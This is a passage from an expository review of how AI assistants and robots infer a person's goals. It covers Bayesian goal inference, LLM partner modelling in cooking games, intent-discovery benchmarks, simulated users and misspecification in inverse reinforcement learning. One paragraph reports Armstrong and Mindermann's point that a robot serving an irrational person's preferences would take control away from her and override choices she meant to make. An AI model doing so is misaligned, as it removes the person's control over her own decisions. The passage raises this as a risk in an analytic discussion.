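Suppose the person in the two-dish example has fetched an onion, so the belief in soup is 0.881, and then says, "Can you pass me the big knife?" A language model might give this sentence a probability of 0.002 if the speaker is making soup and 0.004 if the speaker is making salad. The odds of soup then halve, from 7.39 to 3.69, and the belief in soup falls to 0.787.

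*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) presents CLIPS, an early system of this type. CLIPS assumes that a person's goal produces both her actions and instructions, infers the goal from both together, and chooses the help with the lowest expected cost. It cannot ask questions or plan ahead to gain information.

The construction robot in *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* uses a language model to predict a person's actions instead of solving a planning problem for every candidate goal. For each view of the target that the person might have, the model predicts what she would plausibly do. A second call compares these predictions with what she did and gives a compatibility score, which serves as the likelihood in Bayes' rule. The planner and the conversation module both receive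 the resulting belief, and an ordinary program rejects physically impossible moves.

The score is only a substitute for a probability, and it covers the person's whole history of actions. If the robot multiplies it by the previous belief, as the paper's formula implies, it counts the person's earlier actions twice and becomes overconfident.

Five graduate students tried the robot, which used the small model GPT-5.4 nano. They needed 5.2 steps on average with the belief and 6.4 without it, a difference too small to mean much with five people. A robot trained by self-play did far worse, and four of the five gave up on it. Two copies of that robot had solved the task together every time in simulation, so it probably depended on conventions that people didn't share.

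### From belief to action

An accurate belief about its partner doesn't help an assistant that keeps following a plan it made earlier. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (Goel, Ellendula and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with BayesBeliefAgent, which plays cooking games like Overcooked. Its language model chooses among skills such as chopping or washing dishes, and simple controllers turn each skill into moves.

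The likelihoods come from the agent's controllers, not the language model. For each skill, the agent calculates how probable its partner's recent moves would be if its own controller were making them. It multiplies this probability by a prior based on how often the partner seems to have used that skill before. This takes little computation, but it assumes that the partner carries out each skill much as the agent would.

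Before updating its belief, the agent also checks how probable the latest moves were under the skill it had thought most likely. If they were very improbable, and the estimate had been stable and confident, the agent stops its current plan and asks the language model for a new one. The check comes before the update because the update might shift the belief to a skill that explains the moves, and they would no longer look improbable.

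Goel and colleagues measured a belief-action gap. This is the share of decisions at which the agent has identified its partner's skill correctly but still does something that doesn't complement it, such as the same job. They compared the agent with ProAgent, a language-model planner that doesn't revise its beliefs in this way:

| Kitchen | Partner's skill identified, BayesBeliefAgent | Partner's skill identified, ProAgent | Gap, BayesBeliefAgent | Gap, ProAgent |
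|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 79% | 78% | 20% | 41% |
| Ring-shaped | 71% | 71% | 28% | 38% |
| Divided | 61% | 60% | 42% | 47% |

The two agents identified skills about equally well, so the smaller gap must come from how BayesBeliefAgent uses its belief. In the open kitchen with partners who favoured plating and washing, it scored 1,533 points when it used the belief both to decide when to replan and as input to the language model. It scored 1,405 with only the first use, 1,190 with only the second, and 1,080 with neither. Scores varied a lot, though, and the version without a belief did best in one of the nine combinations of kitchen and partners.

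Agents that replanned at fixed intervals or after certain events scored about as well as BayesBeliefAgent, but they replanned dozens of times per game or more, while it usually replanned only a few times. Its main advantage over them is therefore that it needs less computation. GAMMA, which learns the game through reinforcement learning, still scored higher in six of the nine combinations. All the partners were simulated, and the language models were GPT-4o and GPT-5.2.

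### Training on a partner's reasoning

*TOM2VEC* (Sivakumaran, Bansal and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to predict what its partner is thinking. During training, both are copies of Qwen3-8B. The partner writes out its reasoning before it acts, and computes an internal vector for each token it writes. The researchers select ten of these vectors as targets. They take the vectors at the start and end of the reasoning, divide the sentences in between into eight groups, and take one vector from the middle of each group.

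The agent can't see the partner's reasoning or private information. From its own context, it produces ten vectors in sequence, using each one as the next input instead of turning it into a word. Training minimises

1 − (1/10) · Σ_k cos(ẑ_k, z_k)

where ẑ_k is the agent's vector, z_k is the target, and the cosine is 1 when the two point in the same direction. Nothing in this objective rewards good play. After training, the agent produces its ten vectors first, then reasons and acts with them in its context.

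Training raised the agent's average score across three Overcooked kitchens from 94.7 to 106.7. An agent given its partner's next action and intentions scored 117.7, so the training closed about half the gap. A version trained to write a summary of its partner's reasoning scored only 97.6. Sivakumaran and colleagues argue that a sentence tends to commit the agent to one account of its partner, while a vector can combine several. Their comparison doesn't include a text that lists several possibilities with probabilities, which might have done better than a single summary.

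The trained agent also answered six-option multiple-choice questions about its partner more accurately. Accuracy rose from 55.3% to 64.0% on the partner's next action, and from 41.7% to 52.3% on what the partner believed the agent was trying to do. The training also helped with unfamiliar partners, adding 17.3 points on average when GPT-5.4 was the partner.

However, all the partners were language models. The method can't train directly on people, because they don't leave a written record of their reasoning, let alone one in the form of a model's internal vectors. Engineers also can't read or correct the ten vectors.

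### Finding out which task the user means

To test how well assistants discover a user's intent, Dai and colleagues started with fully specified tasks in online shopping, professional work and command-line computing. One language model rewrote each task as a vague request, and another played a user who knew the full version. The assistant could talk to the simulated user for up to 15 turns. It then ranked 15 similar tasks, one of which was the user's. A random ranking would put that task first 6.7% of the time.

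With the vaguest requests, 14 models averaged 22.0% in shopping, 27.6% in professional work and 32.2% in computing. The best scores were 53.9% in shopping, by Qwen3.5-35B, and 40.0% in professional work and 61.2% in computing, both by Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 14 models scored between 81% and 88% when the shopping tasks were fully specified, so models could do a task well and still be poor at identifying it.

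GPT-5.4 usually started the task after one or two turns. Dai and colleagues' combined score suggests that this was too early:

1.5 · r − 0.02 · T

where *r* runs from 1 if the assistant ranks the right task first to 0 if it ranks it last, and *T* is the number of turns. Moving the right task up by one place is worth 1.5/14, or about 0.107, as much as five turns. Stopping early therefore pays only if several more questions would barely improve the ranking. The researchers ran the models with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting, so the results may understate what the same models could do.

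Fifty people then took the assistant's role, each in one shopping conversation with a simulated user who began with a fairly detailed request. They identified the right product 48.0% of the time, compared with 36.9% for the best model, GLM-5.1, and about 25% for the median model. The standard errors were 7.1 points for people and 6.0 for GLM-5.1, so the difference between them could easily be chance. The lead over the median model is less likely to be. The study used only five products, and results varied greatly between them. Half of the models found the right dog treats every time, more reliably than people did, but almost no model ever found the right travel mug.

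The researchers then gave the models transcripts of the human assistants' conversations and asked them to guess the product. The median rose to 49.5%, and eight of the 14 models beat the people who had held the conversations. The models were evidently better at drawing conclusions from good evidence than at obtaining it.

Training improved this only partly. Reinforcement learning on the combined score raised the accuracy of the small model Qwen3.5-9B from 15.2% to 23.6%. The share of conversations in which it was confidently wrong changed more, falling from 53.0% to 18.8%. Its stated uncertainty also fell less during a conversation than it had before training, when the model became more certain without becoming right.

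### When the user changes her mind

Dai and colleagues' users keep the same task throughout. To study changes, Tack and colleagues took problems with known answers and constructed conversations backwards from them. The last turn leaves the user wanting exactly the original problem, and the earlier turns contain missing details, different values or a related task. Each conversation in the main test has two reveals, two revisions and two switches. The table gives the accuracy of GPT 5.5, the newest OpenAI model they tested:

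| Task | Whole problem at once | After six changes |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 99.0% | 80.5% |
| Database queries | 80.0% | 71.0% |
| Web search | 65.0% | 57.0% |
| Software repair | 86.0% | 80.0% |

The earlier GPT 5.1 scored 82.0% on the changing mathematics problems, slightly more than GPT 5.5, but only 34.0% on search. Newer models therefore seem to handle only some kinds of change better. GPT 5.1 also scored zero on software repair, mainly because it ran out of tool calls, so that result is weak evidence about whether it understood the user.

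Switches were the hardest type of change. With two changes of a single type, GPT 5.5 scored 96.0% on mathematics after reveals, 97.0% after revisions and 87.5% after switches. In a switch, the user's new task shares some details with the old one, so the assistant has to keep part of what it learned and discard the rest.

Errors can come from misunderstanding the user's current intent or from failing to act on it. To separate the two, the researchers restated her exact intent at every turn. On database queries with two switches, this raised GPT 5.5's accuracy from 65% to 75%, compared with 80% when the model was given the whole problem at once. So about two-thirds of the loss came from failing to track her intent, and the rest may have come from the old material still in the context. This split is approximate because the test used only 100 problems.

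The users in the main test followed a script and ignored what the assistant said. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a simple check, such as confirming the new request before starting, would prevent many of these errors.

### Users who are wrong about the system

A request can be misleading because the user misunderstands what the system can do. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks a bank's chatbot to pay her rent. She expects it to schedule a credit card payment for the end of the month, but it pays immediately from her current account and leaves her overdrawn. The chatbot does what she asked, but her request left out conditions she assumed it would meet.

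Sikes and Sreedharan tested this with planning problems such as stacking blocks, delivering packages and operating rovers. The simulated user had false beliefs about the starting situation. The model received her beliefs, the actual situation, some of her goals, and the plan she expected the system to follow. It had to list all her goals, including the unstated ones.

No model asked a question unless the researchers told it to. When they did, another language model that knew the true goals answered. The table shows how often two of the models listed exactly the right goals:

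| Model and task | Without questions | With questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B, blocks | 13% | 42% |
| Gemma-4-26B, rovers | 22% | 21% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, blocks | 19% | 27% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, rovers | 52% | 37% |

Asking questions could make the results worse because the simulated user's answers were sometimes false or confusing. On average, Qwen added at least one wrong goal to 11% of its lists without questions and to 36% with them. A Bayesian assistant would give an answer less weight if its source was unreliable, as Asmar and Kochenderfer's agent did with its adviser. Sometimes the simulated user listed all her goals, which left the assistant nothing to infer. The study covered only fairly small open models, so it doesn't show how stronger ones would perform.

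### Exact beliefs and the choices that follow

Giving a model the correct belief and letting it choose the action separates inference errors from decision errors more cleanly. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) does this in a benchmark where the hidden state is a partner's reliability, not a user's intent. Each scenario has three decisions, and its rules specify every probability and penalty, so the researchers could compute the best choice exactly.

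In one scenario, a partner does two jobs of the same kind, with a different one in between. With probability 0.7 the partner is good at this kind and succeeds 90% of the time, and otherwise it succeeds 30% of the time. One success raises the probability that it is good to 0.875. A software change then redraws its ability with probability 0.4, at even odds, which lowers the figure to

0.6 × 0.875 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.725

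The last job will then succeed with probability 0.735. A failure loses 12 points, so delegating loses 12 × 0.265 = 3.18 points on average. Using a guaranteed backup loses 3.5 points, so the model should delegate. If the model is given the figure 0.725, it only has to do the last part of this calculation.

Chu and Huang supplied exact beliefs in 24 of their 324 scenarios and compared decisions made with and without them after identical histories. In 396 comparisons across seven models, supplying the beliefs corrected 18 decisions and introduced 10 errors. Claude Haiku 4.5 accounted for six of the corrections and five of the new errors. Most decisions were right either way. Each model ran each scenario only once per condition, so some of the changes may be random.

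The other scenarios give clearer evidence of poor decisions. In 32 of them, paying to test a partner was not worthwhile, but Claude Sonnet 5 paid for a test in 29 of these and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. Of the 108 unnecessary tests that all the models bought, 61 had no value even before subtracting the fee. In 15 other scenarios, the best first move gave up a little reward to learn about a partner through ordinary work. Sonnet made that move only once, although it readily bought explicit audits when they were worthwhile.

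Dai and colleagues' models asked too few questions, while Chu and Huang's bought too many tests. One likely reason is that Chu and Huang listed testing as an option with a price, while an assistant in a conversation has to think of a useful question itself.

GPT-5.6 Sol avoided nearly all of these mistakes, making the best choice at all three stages in 96.9% of the scenarios. A strong model can therefore decide well when given the probabilities. The newest OpenAI model that Dai and colleagues tested was GPT-5.4, and the newest that Tack and colleagues tested was GPT-5.5. Neither study included Sol or later models, so their figures may be too low for current assistants.

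### Simulated users

Most of these experiments replaced the user with a language model or a script. A simulated user's intent is known, so researchers can check whether the assistant found it. It can also repeat the same conversation with many assistants and supply the huge amount of practice that reinforcement learning needs, as the simulated builder did for AssistanceZero. Google Research's *Verifiable Social Reasoning for LLM Assistants* applies the same idea to a related problem. One simulated character has a hidden motive, and another describes their dealings to an assistant. The researchers can then compare the assistant's guess with the true motive.

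In POMDP terms, a user simulator is the behaviour model, and an assistant trained with it learns to respond to the simulator's habits. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 simulators with 451 people on the same 165 customer-service tasks. The simulators varied less than the people and were more cooperative. They gave more information at the start, complained less when something went wrong, and often rated the assistant more favourably. Training with them gives an assistant less incentive to learn to ask for missing information or notice that a user is unhappy.

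*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on retail tasks. The same assistant's success rate varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the user. Simulated users made assistants look worse than they were on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones. The simulations were least accurate for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English, so a developer who tests only in simulation could miss problems that affect some groups more than others.

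Dai and colleagues checked their simulator by having people play the user with three of the models. The assistants found the right product 40.9% of the time with people and 42.0% with simulated users, and the conversations were about the same length. These people were describing tasks they had already completed, so they knew what they wanted. The check doesn't cover users who are still working out what they want, which is the situation where the models did worst. Scores also changed noticeably when the researchers altered how the simulated user's intent develops, so the averages of 22% to 32% depend partly on the simulator's design.

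## When the model of the person is wrong

Simulated users are one source of error in a behaviour model. Another is that designers who write a model by hand have to simplify the person before they can calculate anything. A robot may assume someone is teaching it when they are just doing the task, meet a cook who fits none of the types on its list, or work with someone quite unlike the partner it trained with.

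The assistant's hypotheses may not include the person's true goal, for example if she wants burgers and the assistant considers only soup and salad. Or they may include her goal, but the behaviour model is wrong about how people with that goal act. Both are forms of misspecification, which means that the model's possibilities don't include the true person. Non-identifiability is a different problem, in which the model allows for the true person but also for someone with another goal who would behave in exactly the same way. Watching her for longer can't settle which of them she is. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, expect that nobody will fully eliminate either problem, except perhaps in very narrow domains.

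### The least bad explanation

Because Bayes' rule only compares the hypotheses with one another, enough of her actions will settle the belief on the θ with the smallest

Σ_a p(a) · log [ p(a) / P(a | θ) ]

where p(a) is how often she really takes action *a*, and P(a | θ) is the behaviour model's probability for it. The sum is the KL divergence between her real behaviour and the model's prediction, and it is zero only if the prediction is exactly right. The smallest value on the list may still be large.

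Suppose she is making burgers, which need a bit of everything, so she fetches onions 40% of the time, and lettuces and bowls 30% each. After 50 fetches, she will typically have brought 20 onions, 15 lettuces and 15 bowls. If the assistant assumes β = 1, the five extra onions multiply the odds of soup by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and it becomes 99.995% sure that she wants soup. Yet those 50 fetches are about 35,000 times as probable under a model in which she picks items at random as under the soup model. The assistant never makes that comparison, because random choice isn't one of its hypotheses.

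The assistant can also become confident without its belief ever settling. If she wants soup or salad but actually picks items at random, the two hypotheses predict her choices equally badly, and each onion or lettuce she picks shifts the belief toward soup or salad. After 100 fetches, the assistant is at least 98.2% sure of one dish about 85% of the time, and it is wrong in half of those cases.

Two fetches are enough to mislead the assistant. Suppose she picks at random and fetches two onions. The assistant raises its belief in soup to 0.982 and expects to earn 10 × 0.982 − 5 = 4.82 by committing to it. But her onions carry no information about the dish, so the true expectation is 0.

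A more cautious assistant splits its initial belief evenly between β = 0 and β = 1, which gives it four hypotheses:

| She wants | β | Probability before | Probability of two onions | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soup | 1 | 0.25 | 0.443 | 0.658 |
| Salad | 1 | 0.25 | 0.008 | 0.012 |
| Soup | 0 | 0.25 | 0.111 | 0.165 |
| Salad | 0 | 0.25 | 0.111 | 0.165 |

Its belief in soup is now 0.823. This is below the threshold of 0.9, so if there is time for a question, it asks her and earns 4.

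This caution loses 0.82 points with someone who really has β = 1, because committing would have earned 4.82 on average, but it gains 4 with a random picker. The assistant still doesn't know which kind of partner it has. It has lowered the probability that she picks at random from 0.5 to 0.33, since two onions in a row look deliberate. If a random picker fetched four onions in a row, which has a 1 in 81 chance of happening, even the cautious assistant would commit to soup.

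### Preferences or mistakes

In that example, the designer decided in advance which kinds of mistake the person could make. An assistant might instead try to learn from her behaviour both what she wants and how she goes wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an assistant cannot separate the two using behaviour alone.

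Suppose we describe a person by a reward function R and a planner *p*, which turns any reward function into a policy and contains all her biases and limitations. Suppose also that the assistant has the best possible evidence: it already knows her policy π, meaning what she would do in every situation. It only has to find a pair with p(R) = π. But one possible planner produces π for every reward function, so her behaviour cannot rule out any R. Whatever policy the assistant then follows, there is some reward function for which it loses at least half as much as the worst policy could lose.

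A planner that minimises −R also behaves exactly like one that maximises R. In the two-dish example, suppose someone wants salad but has β = −1, so she favours the items worth least to her. She fetches each item exactly as often as someone who wants soup and has β = 1. If both people are on the assistant's list, seeing her fetch onions will never change the odds between them.

The post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares this with physics, where two theories that always make the same predictions keep the same relative probability whatever the data. The difference doesn't matter to a physicist, who can use either theory, but it matters to an assistant because committing to soup earns 5 with one of these people and −5 with the other.

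More varied evidence does reduce milder kinds of ambiguity. For example, the assistant can put out a bowl so that she has to choose between the onion and the lettuce. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a 2022 proof that a reward function inferred from behaviour in different environments can transfer to new ones, even if it isn't fully determined, provided the original environments differ enough in how actions work. Varied evidence doesn't help with the perverse salad-maker, who behaves the same as the soup-maker in every kitchen.

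### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

When two theories fit the data equally well, scientists usually prefer the simpler one, and a perverse salad-maker sounds more complicated than an ordinary soup-maker. Armstrong and Mindermann test whether choosing the simplest pair would identify the right one. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object.

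Running the planner of any fitting pair on its reward function gives π. A program for the pair is therefore almost a program for π, and no fitting pair can be much shorter than π itself. These three pairs are hardly any longer:

| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Ignores the reward function and follows π | Zero everywhere |
| Maximises immediate reward | 1 for doing what π does, 0 for anything else |
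| Minimises immediate reward | −1 for doing what π does, 0 for anything else |

In the second row, she is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what she does, including her mistakes. An assistant that favours short programs would rank all three pairs near the top.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that any sensible pair must be longer, because it has to specify people's errors in detail. For example, irrelevant numbers such as the last digits of a social security number affect how much people will pay for things, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as rational, so choosing one account of her errors adds information that isn't in her policy. This part of their argument is a conjecture. The problem with the opposite reward function doesn't depend on it, because two extra minus signs barely change the length of a program.

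All these lengths depend on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the sensible pair is very short, but they would have to already know which pair is sensible.

### Assumptions and other evidence

People judge each other's wishes and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions beyond simplicity, which they call normative assumptions. In the two-dish kitchen, the small assumption that β is positive is enough to rule out the perverse salad-maker, and anyone who uses the Boltzmann model in the usual way already makes it. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out inferring goals, but it does mean that success depends on assumptions that behaviour can't confirm.

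The robot's assumptions about a person affect how much control she keeps. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a robot trying to serve an irrational person's preferences as well as possible would take control away from her. If it mistakes an unusual preference for an error, it may override a choice she meant to make.

Another reply is to look inside the person's decision process. In one of their examples, Alice is playing poker with Bob and has a very strong hand, which only one unlikely pair of cards could beat. She calls. She may want Bob's money and think she will probably win, because her hand is so strong. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and think she will lose because his confident play suggests that he holds the unlikely pair. She calls either way, but a printout of her algorithm would show which explanation is right, as long as its variable names meant what they seem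 to mean. With a real person, someone would have to work out what the corresponding brain activity represents.

Asking the person what she wants is far easier, but her answers are behaviour too, and someone who pursues the opposite of what she wants might also say she wants the opposite. An assistant that takes her at her word assumes that she is honest and knows what she wants. These assumptions will sometimes be wrong, but they are much easier to defend than a detailed theory of her mistakes.

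### How much error is too much

Any behaviour model a designer chooses will be slightly wrong. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong et al., 2022) proves that tiny errors in the worst possible places in the model can cause very large errors in the inferred reward.

For example, if a person chooses between two items with β = 1 and takes the better one 99.9% of the time, she must value it log(0.999/0.001) = 6.9 points more than the other. If she takes it 99.99% of the time, the difference is 9.2 points. A change of 0.09 percentage points in her behaviour has moved the inferred difference by 2.3 points. If she were taking each item about half the time, the same change would move it by less than 0.004 points.

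Hong and colleagues also prove that the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model if the likelihood is strongly log-concave, which means that its logarithm curves downwards everywhere by at least some fixed amount. In the two-item choice, the curvature is p(1 − p), where *p* is the probability that she takes the better item. It is 0.25 when *p* is 0.5 but only about 0.001 when *p* is 0.999. A designer who knows that the items never differ by more than 2 points can rule out the region where the curvature is close to zero, and a small error in the model then causes only a small error in the reward. The paper's experiments, some of which used demonstrations from ten people, were consistent with this bound.

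Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that whether the condition usually holds is an open question. They also object to measuring the error as a numerical distance between reward functions. Doubling every value in the two-dish table changes the numbers a lot but leaves her preferences the same. Changing the value of soup from 0.001 to −0.001 barely changes the numbers but reverses her preference.

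Skalse and Abate (2022) had earlier asked, in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which errors are harmless if the assistant has unlimited data. No error is harmless if the assistant assumes that people always act optimally. But if it assumes the Boltzmann model, it still infers a reward function with the right best policies as long as the person takes the best actions most often and each of the other actions occasionally, whatever the exact probabilities. If the assistant also needs to rank all the other policies correctly, it can be wrong only about β.

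In the two-dish kitchen, an assistant that assumes β = 1 when the true value is 0.5 will therefore identify the right dish eventually. But the result requires β to be positive, so it doesn't cover a person who picks at random. It also helps little if the assistant must commit after two onions, because the wrong β still makes it overconfident at that point.

Errors about discounting are much worse. In their 2024 work on sensitivity, Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when they rank all policies identically, to 1. They prove that if the assumed discount factor is off by any amount, the distance between the true and inferred reward functions can reach at least 0.5, which means the two are almost unrelated. The same is true of errors about how actions change the world.

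The reason is that some payments have no effect on behaviour at one discount factor but do at another. Suppose a reward function pays 900 points for entering the kitchen and then deducts 100 for every later step spent there. For someone who stays for good, the total at a discount factor of 0.9 is

900 − 100 · (0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 900 − 900 = 0

A charge of 1,000 for leaving makes the total zero for shorter visits too. An assistant that assumes a discount factor of 0.9 can't tell whether these payments are part of her reward function, so it may infer a reward function that includes them. If her discount factor is 0.91, the deductions come to 1,011, and the inferred reward function gives her a reason worth 111 points to stay out of the kitchen. Multiplying all the payments by a thousand would multiply the error by a thousand.

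These are worst cases, and an assistant that considers only soup and salad would never infer such a reward function. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible reward functions may avoid the problem, provided that the true one is still among them. Shortening the list of goals limits the damage from a wrong behaviour model but makes it more likely that the true goal is missing.

Experiments suggest that ordinary errors in the model matter too. In *Human irrationality* (2021), Chan and colleagues simulated people with various biases and inferred their rewards twice, once with the correct model of the bias and once with a Boltzmann model. Using the wrong model harmed inference far more than the biases themselves did. Some biases made inference easier when the model included them. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because she can't see a large one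 farther away. Under the Boltzmann model, her choice implies that the nearby reward is worth nearly as much as the large one.

Earlier methods, including those that estimate people's errors, mostly assumed that a person's policy stays fixed while the assistant watches. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) relaxes this assumption and infers the preferences of someone who is still learning the task.

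An assistant may not need an accurate model if it only has to make the right choice. Noti, Donahue and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning*, study an algorithm that chooses which tests a doctor should order. She then predicts a patient's risk from the results, weighting each test by her own beliefs:

| Test | True weight | Doctor's weight | Effect of ordering it on her squared error |
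|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | +0.16 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.04 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.15 | −0.0075 |

For a single patient, the algorithm should recommend tests 2 and 3. Test 1 is the most informative, but the doctor would overreact to it. In this model, a test helps if her weight for it is between zero and twice the true weight, so any estimate above 0.6 of her weight for test 1 leads to the same recommendation. Noti and colleagues show more generally that the algorithm can tolerate large errors when the options differ greatly in value.

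An error about whether she learns is harder to discover. Suppose she learns a test's true weight by using it once. If there are three or more patients and they count equally, the algorithm should recommend all the tests from the start. An algorithm built on the false assumption that she can't learn will never recommend test 1, so it will never observe her learning to use it.

### Treating β as confidence in the model

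The cautious assistant that considered two values of β is a small version of a method from robotics. In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) had a quadcopter cross a room where someone was walking. The quadcopter used a model in which people head straight for one of a few known places. Fisac and colleagues took a low β to mean that the model doesn't fit the person, for whatever reason, whereas it usually means that the person is careless.

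The robot keeps a joint belief over her destination and about ten values of β. Between observations it moves the belief about β slightly towards uniform, so that its confidence in its model of her can fall and later recover. When β is low, its predictions of her position are more spread out, and it gives her more room. It accepts a path only if the estimated probability of a collision is at most 1%.

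The researchers recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated quadcopter. They compared inferring β with fixing it at 0.05 or at 10. When people walked straight to a known place, all three methods did about equally well. When people stepped around a coffee spill that the robot didn't know about, the robot that inferred β kept farther away from them than the other two and finished sooner. When people headed for an unknown place, it kept a similar distance and finished several seconds earlier.

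The method assumes that people don't react to the robot, and the recorded walkers couldn't. It also suits avoidance better than assistance. A quadcopter can keep its distance from a person whose movements it predicts poorly, but an assistant can't help by staying away. As β falls, the assistant gives less weight to everything she does, including her attempts to correct it. At β = 0, the probability it assigns to soup would stay the same even if she fetched only lettuces.

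### Noticing that no goal fits

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) applies the same idea to a robot that learns what people want. In its example, a robot arm is carrying a cup, and someone pushes the arm down because she wants cups kept close to the table. None of the robot's hypotheses include distance to the table, so her push looks almost random under all of them and β is low for each. The robot can then conclude that it doesn't understand the push, instead of learning something false from it.

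This doesn't tell the robot what she wants, so someone still has to add the missing goal. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge a deeper limitation, which is that a goal on the list may explain her behaviour fairly well by accident, and the robot then mistakes a missing goal for slight noise. The more flexible the hypotheses are, the more often this will happen.

For example, if the assistant can fit any β to the burger-maker's fetches, the best fit for soup is about 0.15. A soup-maker that careless predicts her fetches almost as well as the truth does, so the assistant sees no sign that a goal is missing. Inferring β delays the mistake but doesn't prevent it. After 50 fetches, the assistant is only about 82% sure of soup instead of 99.995%, but after 500 it is again almost certain.

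### Widening her options

An assistant can also try to help without inferring a goal. In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) train assistants to increase a person's empowerment, which is roughly how much her actions influence what happens next. If she can bring about *n* different outcomes and each is equally likely, her empowerment is log₂ n bits. For example, unlocking a cupboard that holds an onion and a lettuce gives her one bit of choice, whichever dish she wants to make. Du and colleagues describe situations where this works better than inferring goals, because the goals are ambiguous or the assistant's list of possible goals is wrong.

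*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers et al., 2024) proves that, over a long enough horizon, a person's empowerment sets a lower bound on a measure of her expected reward. An assistant that raises her empowerment therefore raises that lower bound. The proof assumes that all reward functions of a certain size are equally likely, so no outcome is more likely to matter to her than any other.

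That assumption is hard to accept in a kitchen. If a second cupboard contains 16 spices, unlocking it gives the person a choice worth four bits, so the assistant would open it before the one with the onion and the lettuce, even if she is following a soup recipe. A designer could correct this by giving some outcomes more weight, but would then need to know what people are likely to want, and the method was supposed to work without that knowledge.

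The assistant also has little reason to finish anything. Starting the soup uses up ingredients and makes salad harder, so it reduces what the cook can still bring about. When the assistant has no idea what the cook wants, holding back loses nothing on average, since committing at even odds earns 0. But holding back with a careful cook who has fetched two onions gives up the 4.82 points that the assistant could have earned by making soup.
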